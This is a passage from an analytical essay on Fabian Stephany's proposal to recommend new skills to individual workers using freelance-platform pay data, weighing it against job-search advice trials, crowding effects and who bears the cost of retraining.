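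Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) highlights two less striking figures from the same research. Hourly rates in AI-related postings were only 1.5% higher, while hired freelancers worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. The 1.5% covers any AI-related posting and is based on the rates clients advertised, so it does not update the 21% premium for AI skills. Still, the two figures suggest that clients want broader projects and are paying mainly for the additional work.

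Clients may also be giving less weight to what freelancers know. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. In the job categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7%. Profiles, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would get hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. The change is modest, but it weakens the case for trying to earn more by adding skills to a profile.

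AI can also make new skills easier to learn, which ought to help people move into a different domain. The freelancers Imteyaz and colleagues studied often used chatbots to explore unfamiliar skills in private, partly because their peers were also competitors and hesitated to share what they knew. But they had trouble proving their new skills to clients, a problem the researchers call "invisible competencies". The usual proof on a platform is a well-reviewed project, and freelancers were reluctant to take on projects that required skills they were still learning, because one bad review could lose them later work.

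## What was proposed to governments and training providers, and how was it received?

The 2021 proposal takes up the last two sentences of the commentary. Stephany asks researchers and policymakers to work with freelance platforms and online course providers on a service that recommends a skill to each learner. The recommendations would change as new data on skills and pay came in. He does not discuss who would run the service, who would pay for it or how anyone would check that it worked.

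Stephany had already started on a tool of this kind. His February 2021 preprint describes a "cross-skilling compass" for people entering the job market and for retraining campaigns, and links to a first interactive prototype. The commentary, published two months later, does not mention it. The Oxford Internet Institute's page for SkillScale, the research project Stephany now leads, still promises to support "automated, individual, and far-sighted suggestions" on training, but doesn't mention the compass. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the prototype, so it probably never got beyond a demonstration.

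Stephany thought the compass might be most valuable in regions with weak education systems, but online data can also mislead most in those regions. *Perspectives on policy and practice* (2021), which Cedefop wrote with the OECD, the International Labour Organization and others, warns that online recruitment in low-income countries covers mostly urban, formal and white-collar jobs. The warning is about job advertisements and CVs in general, not Stephany's tool. The compass might still help a freelancer in Nairobi who sells to clients abroad, but it would be much less useful to a neighbour looking for work in the city.

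### From learners to public agencies

In *Closing the Digital Skill Gap*, a policy paper for IE University in Spain, Stephany (2022) proposed a tool where workers would enter their skills, see where they stood on the skill map and receive advice from a public training body. He named Cedefop as a main beneficiary, which is slightly odd because Cedefop supplies research to policymakers and does not advise individual workers. A national employment service would suit the tool better.

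Stephany's advice also changed. In 2021 he favoured skills from a different but adjacent domain. In the policy paper he wants workers to move into occupations "closely related to their existing skill set", with as little retraining as possible. That is sensible for someone who has just lost a job, but it gives more weight to the cost of learning and less to the benefits of cross-skilling.

The policy paper also summarises a new analysis of 393 digital skills in 12 freelance occupations. The effect on pay varied widely for many skills, and only a small set had a clear positive effect. A training agency would need to know which skills those were to use the finding, but the published text has the placeholders "X and Y" and, a few lines later, "X, Y and Z" where the examples should be.

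Stephany also wanted official classifications of skills to keep up with the market. The European Union has a standard list, ESCO, which employment services can use to describe both jobs and jobseekers. New occupations take time to get onto such lists, and in the meantime training providers struggle to describe what employers want. Platform data could reveal new clusters of skills earlier, and Stephany suggested starting with "AI" and "green" jobs. This proposal needs less evidence than personal advice does, since an agency can learn that two skills increasingly appear together without knowing how either affects pay.

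*Using online data to glimpse into the future of work*, an article from Bruegel, the Brussels think tank where Stephany is a fellow, connects the idea to two measures the European Commission was already promoting: individual learning accounts, which give people a personal budget for training, and micro-credentials, which certify what they learned on a short course. Stephany also presented the research to the European Training Foundation, an EU agency that works with neighbouring countries, in a webinar in November 2022. The slides mostly cover Stephany and Teutloff's results on the price of skills, with little on how an agency should use them.

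### Getting hold of the data

Stephany's proposal is most detailed on data access. Platforms put information behind paywalls, restrict automated collection and have sometimes threatened researchers with legal action. In February 2022 the European Commission proposed a Data Act that would let public bodies demand data from companies in cases of "exceptional need". Stephany welcomed the draft but wanted it to permit web-scraping, the use of software to copy information from web pages.

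Under Stephany's procedure, a public body would first tell the platform and the EU authorities what it wanted to collect and why, and guarantee that the collection would not harm users' privacy or the platform's business. If the platform refused or did not answer, the public body could start scraping anyway. He would prefer voluntary partnerships.

The draft that Stephany quotes would have let a public body demand data when the lack of it kept the body from carrying out a task that the law had explicitly given it. Stephany and Bruegel both write as though the body would always have to prove a "public emergency", which seems too strict. An employment service with a legal duty to advise jobseekers might have tried the first ground without arguing that a skills gap was an emergency.

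The EU kept this route in its 2023 Data Act but limited it to non-personal data. An employment service might obtain average pay by skill, but not the individual freelancer profiles that Stephany uses to build his networks, because those are personal data.

### What one worker would get

Stephany and Teutloff give the example of a Photoshop specialist who might benefit from learning brand strategy, because designing a logo is often part of a larger branding project. Suppose she enters Photoshop, illustration and logo design into the service. The service places her in the design domain, looks for skills that other designers combine with hers, and estimates how much more designers earn with each of those skills. It finds two candidates, brand strategy and motion graphics.

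She needs the rest of this table to choose between them. All the figures are invented and assume that she earns $30 an hour and sells 1,000 hours a year.

| | Brand strategy | Motion graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pay per hour | $3 | $5 |
| Extra income over two years | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Study time | 80 hours | 400 hours |
| Income lost while studying | $2,400 | $12,000 |
| Course fee | $600 | $600 |
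| Net result after two years | +$3,000 | −$2,600 |

A service that ranked skills by pay would recommend motion graphics, which would leave her worse off after two years. After five years, motion graphics would be only $400 ahead, and only if its premium lasted that long. If half of her clients wanted the new skill, the extra income in both columns would halve.

The platform data can supply the first row and help with the second. Course providers know their fees and could estimate study time, at least for people who finish. The designer would have to tell the service how many hours she can spare, whether she has savings, and whether she would enjoy the work. None of this is especially hard to ask for, but the published versions of the proposal don't explain how the service would use it.

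If she wants a job instead of more freelance work, the service also needs data on local vacancies. Cedefop already collects online job advertisements across the EU, but Bruegel points out that they seldom state the pay and don't show how many people could fill the job. Profiles on networking sites such as LinkedIn show what people can do but not what they earn. Freelance platforms cover skills, demand and pay, but only for work that people can do online. Combining the three sources would require a common list of skills, which is a better reason for faster classifications than the one Stephany gives.

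### Does personal advice work?

Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial of skill recommendations drawn from wage data. The closest evidence comes from trials of automated advice to jobseekers about where to apply. These trials give some idea of whether people follow a computer's career advice, but they cannot show whether Stephany's service would raise pay, because they do not test advice about what to learn.

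Michèle Belot, Philipp Kircher and Paul Muller invited about 300 jobseekers in Edinburgh to a computer lab, where they searched for real vacancies once a week for 12 weeks. After three weeks, half of them got a new search page that suggested other occupations, based on the job moves of people in similar work and on overlaps in required skills. In *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost* (2019), the researchers report that these participants considered a broader range of jobs and got more interviews. The effect was strongest for people who had been searching narrowly and unemployed for a few months. The trial was too small to determine whether the extra interviews led to more jobs.

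A much larger trial in France found no effect on employment. It tested Bob Emploi, a website that used jobseekers' own details and labour market data to give them tips and suggest occupations and places to consider. Aïcha Ben Dhia, Bruno Crépon and colleagues worked with the French public employment agency to encourage a random share of 212,277 jobseekers to use the site, and followed the jobseekers for 18 months. In *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?* (2022), they report that users adopted some of the tips but did not search in more occupations or over a wider area.

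One likely reason for the difference is that the Edinburgh page put the suggested jobs into people's search results, while Bob Emploi left users to act on the advice elsewhere. Belot, Kircher and Muller later built suggestions into a job search site for long-term unemployed people in the UK. The effects on finding stable work were positive, but statistically significant only among those who had used the site at least once.

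Stephany's service would be more like Bob Emploi. It would name a skill, and the worker would then have to find a course, finish it and persuade a client or employer to pay for the new skill. That takes much more effort than clicking on an unfamiliar vacancy, so I expect a recommendation would have little effect by itself. It would probably have somewhat more if it came with a paid place on a course and someone to call when the learner got stuck.

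### What if everyone follows the advice?

A recommendation can also lose value if too many people follow it. If the service sends 5,000 designers to learn motion graphics, but clients do not post more projects, the designers will compete with one another and the premium will fall. In *Skills to ‘race with the machines’* (2024), a post for the Berlin research institute HIIG, Stephany and Teutloff themselves observe that a skill's value closely follows supply and demand.

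Job-search advice has already had this problem. Steffen Altmann, Anita Glenny and colleagues gave Danish jobseekers online vacancy information and suggested occupations, and varied the share of jobseekers who received them by region. In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (2022), they report that recipients' hours and earnings rose by 8.5–9.5% over the following year in regions where fewer than half of jobseekers got the advice. Where more people received it, they hurt each other's chances by applying for similar vacancies.

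Recommending skills may work differently from recommending jobs, since a larger supply of motion designers could attract clients who previously couldn't find one. But learning a skill takes longer than applying for a job, which makes crowding harder to correct. Stephany's continuous updates would show a fall in pay only after the first learners had started selling their new skill, and by then thousands of others might be halfway through the course.

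Personal advice should reduce the problem, because people with different skills would receive different suggestions, but how much it helps depends on how different those suggestions are. Software skills have positive premiums in nearly every group of workers, so a system that ranked skills by pay could send designers, writers and accountants to the same programming courses. The service could instead count how many people it had already sent to each skill and spread learners across several good options. It would then sometimes have to give a worker the second-best suggestion for the sake of everyone else, and should tell them when it does.

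### Who takes the risk?

A more political objection is that individual reskilling shifts risk from employers and governments to workers. If the designer spends 400 hours learning motion graphics and the pay premium for it disappears, neither the platform nor the agency that advised her loses anything.

Stephany's account of freelancers makes this concern more pressing. He argues that they learn marketable skills quickly because they can charge for them immediately and have little protection when demand for their old skills falls. Employees respond more slowly because their firm takes part of the gain and bears part of the loss. The speed that makes freelancers informative to study comes partly from their insecurity, so it would be a mistake to try to copy it without asking what employees would give up.

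The proposal still leaves room for governments and employers to support workers. Stephany mentions training levies, tax deductions and shared funding as existing policies, and notes that the workers most exposed to automation, and their employers, are the least likely to invest in training. In their 2024 HIIG post, he and Teutloff say personalised learning should "ideally" take place within firms, and point to Dutch training grants for workers over 45 and in-house courses at Verizon and Citi.

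These proposals do not address the income workers lose while studying. A learning account could cover the designer's $600 course fee, but that is less than 5% of the total cost of learning motion graphics, because she would also give up $12,000 in pay. An employer that trains staff during working hours covers that lost pay, and a government could cover it with a living allowance. Without either, the people most able to follow the advice would be those who could already afford to stop working for a while.

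### Reception

No one appears to have published a critique of the commentary or a reply to it. The objections about crowding and risk are general ones that also apply to it.

The proposal has spread mostly through Stephany's own work. The IE University paper reprints the comparison with music streaming at length, along with the commentary's figures. Stephany and Teutloff repeat the 2021 recommendation almost word for word in the abstract of their 2024 study, but they replace freelance platforms with "data" providers and add that the suggestions should fit a learner's occupational background.

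The proposal's influence on governments is hard to trace. The Oxford Internet Institute reports that Stephany regularly advises the World Bank, the OECD and the United Nations Development Programme, so policymakers have had the chance to hear the idea. But in the HIIG post, he and Teutloff describe personalised learning as something the Commission already recommends and their research supports, not as a proposal that a government has adopted.

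### Where Stephany stands now

Since 2021, Stephany has shifted from studying which skill suits which worker towards studying the demand for AI skills in general. In *AI’s Ripple Effect on Skills and Labour Markets*, a talk on two years of SkillScale, Stephany (2025) reported that companies increasingly value practical AI skills over traditional degrees, and that they compete for scarce workers by offering higher salaries and benefits such as remote work and generous parental leave. *AI skills wanted*, a book chapter linked to Stephany, uses job postings from several countries to document rising demand for both technical AI skills and basic AI literacy.

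If employers in most fields want AI literacy, then the same advice suits many people, which conflicts slightly with the commentary's title. Stephany could reasonably reply that a translator and an accountant still need to learn different things about AI. His 2021 argument would apply to choosing what each should learn. But the newer work on employers' demand gives him less reason to start from each worker's existing skills.

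Stephany's book *Skilled: How to Master the Changing World of Work* addresses workers directly. HIIG's *Book launch* announces a presentation and panel discussion in Berlin on 8 December 2026. The announcement covers an ageing workforce, remote work, AI, and what makes a job desirable, secure or meaningful. These topics go beyond hourly pay, the only benefit the wage equations could measure.
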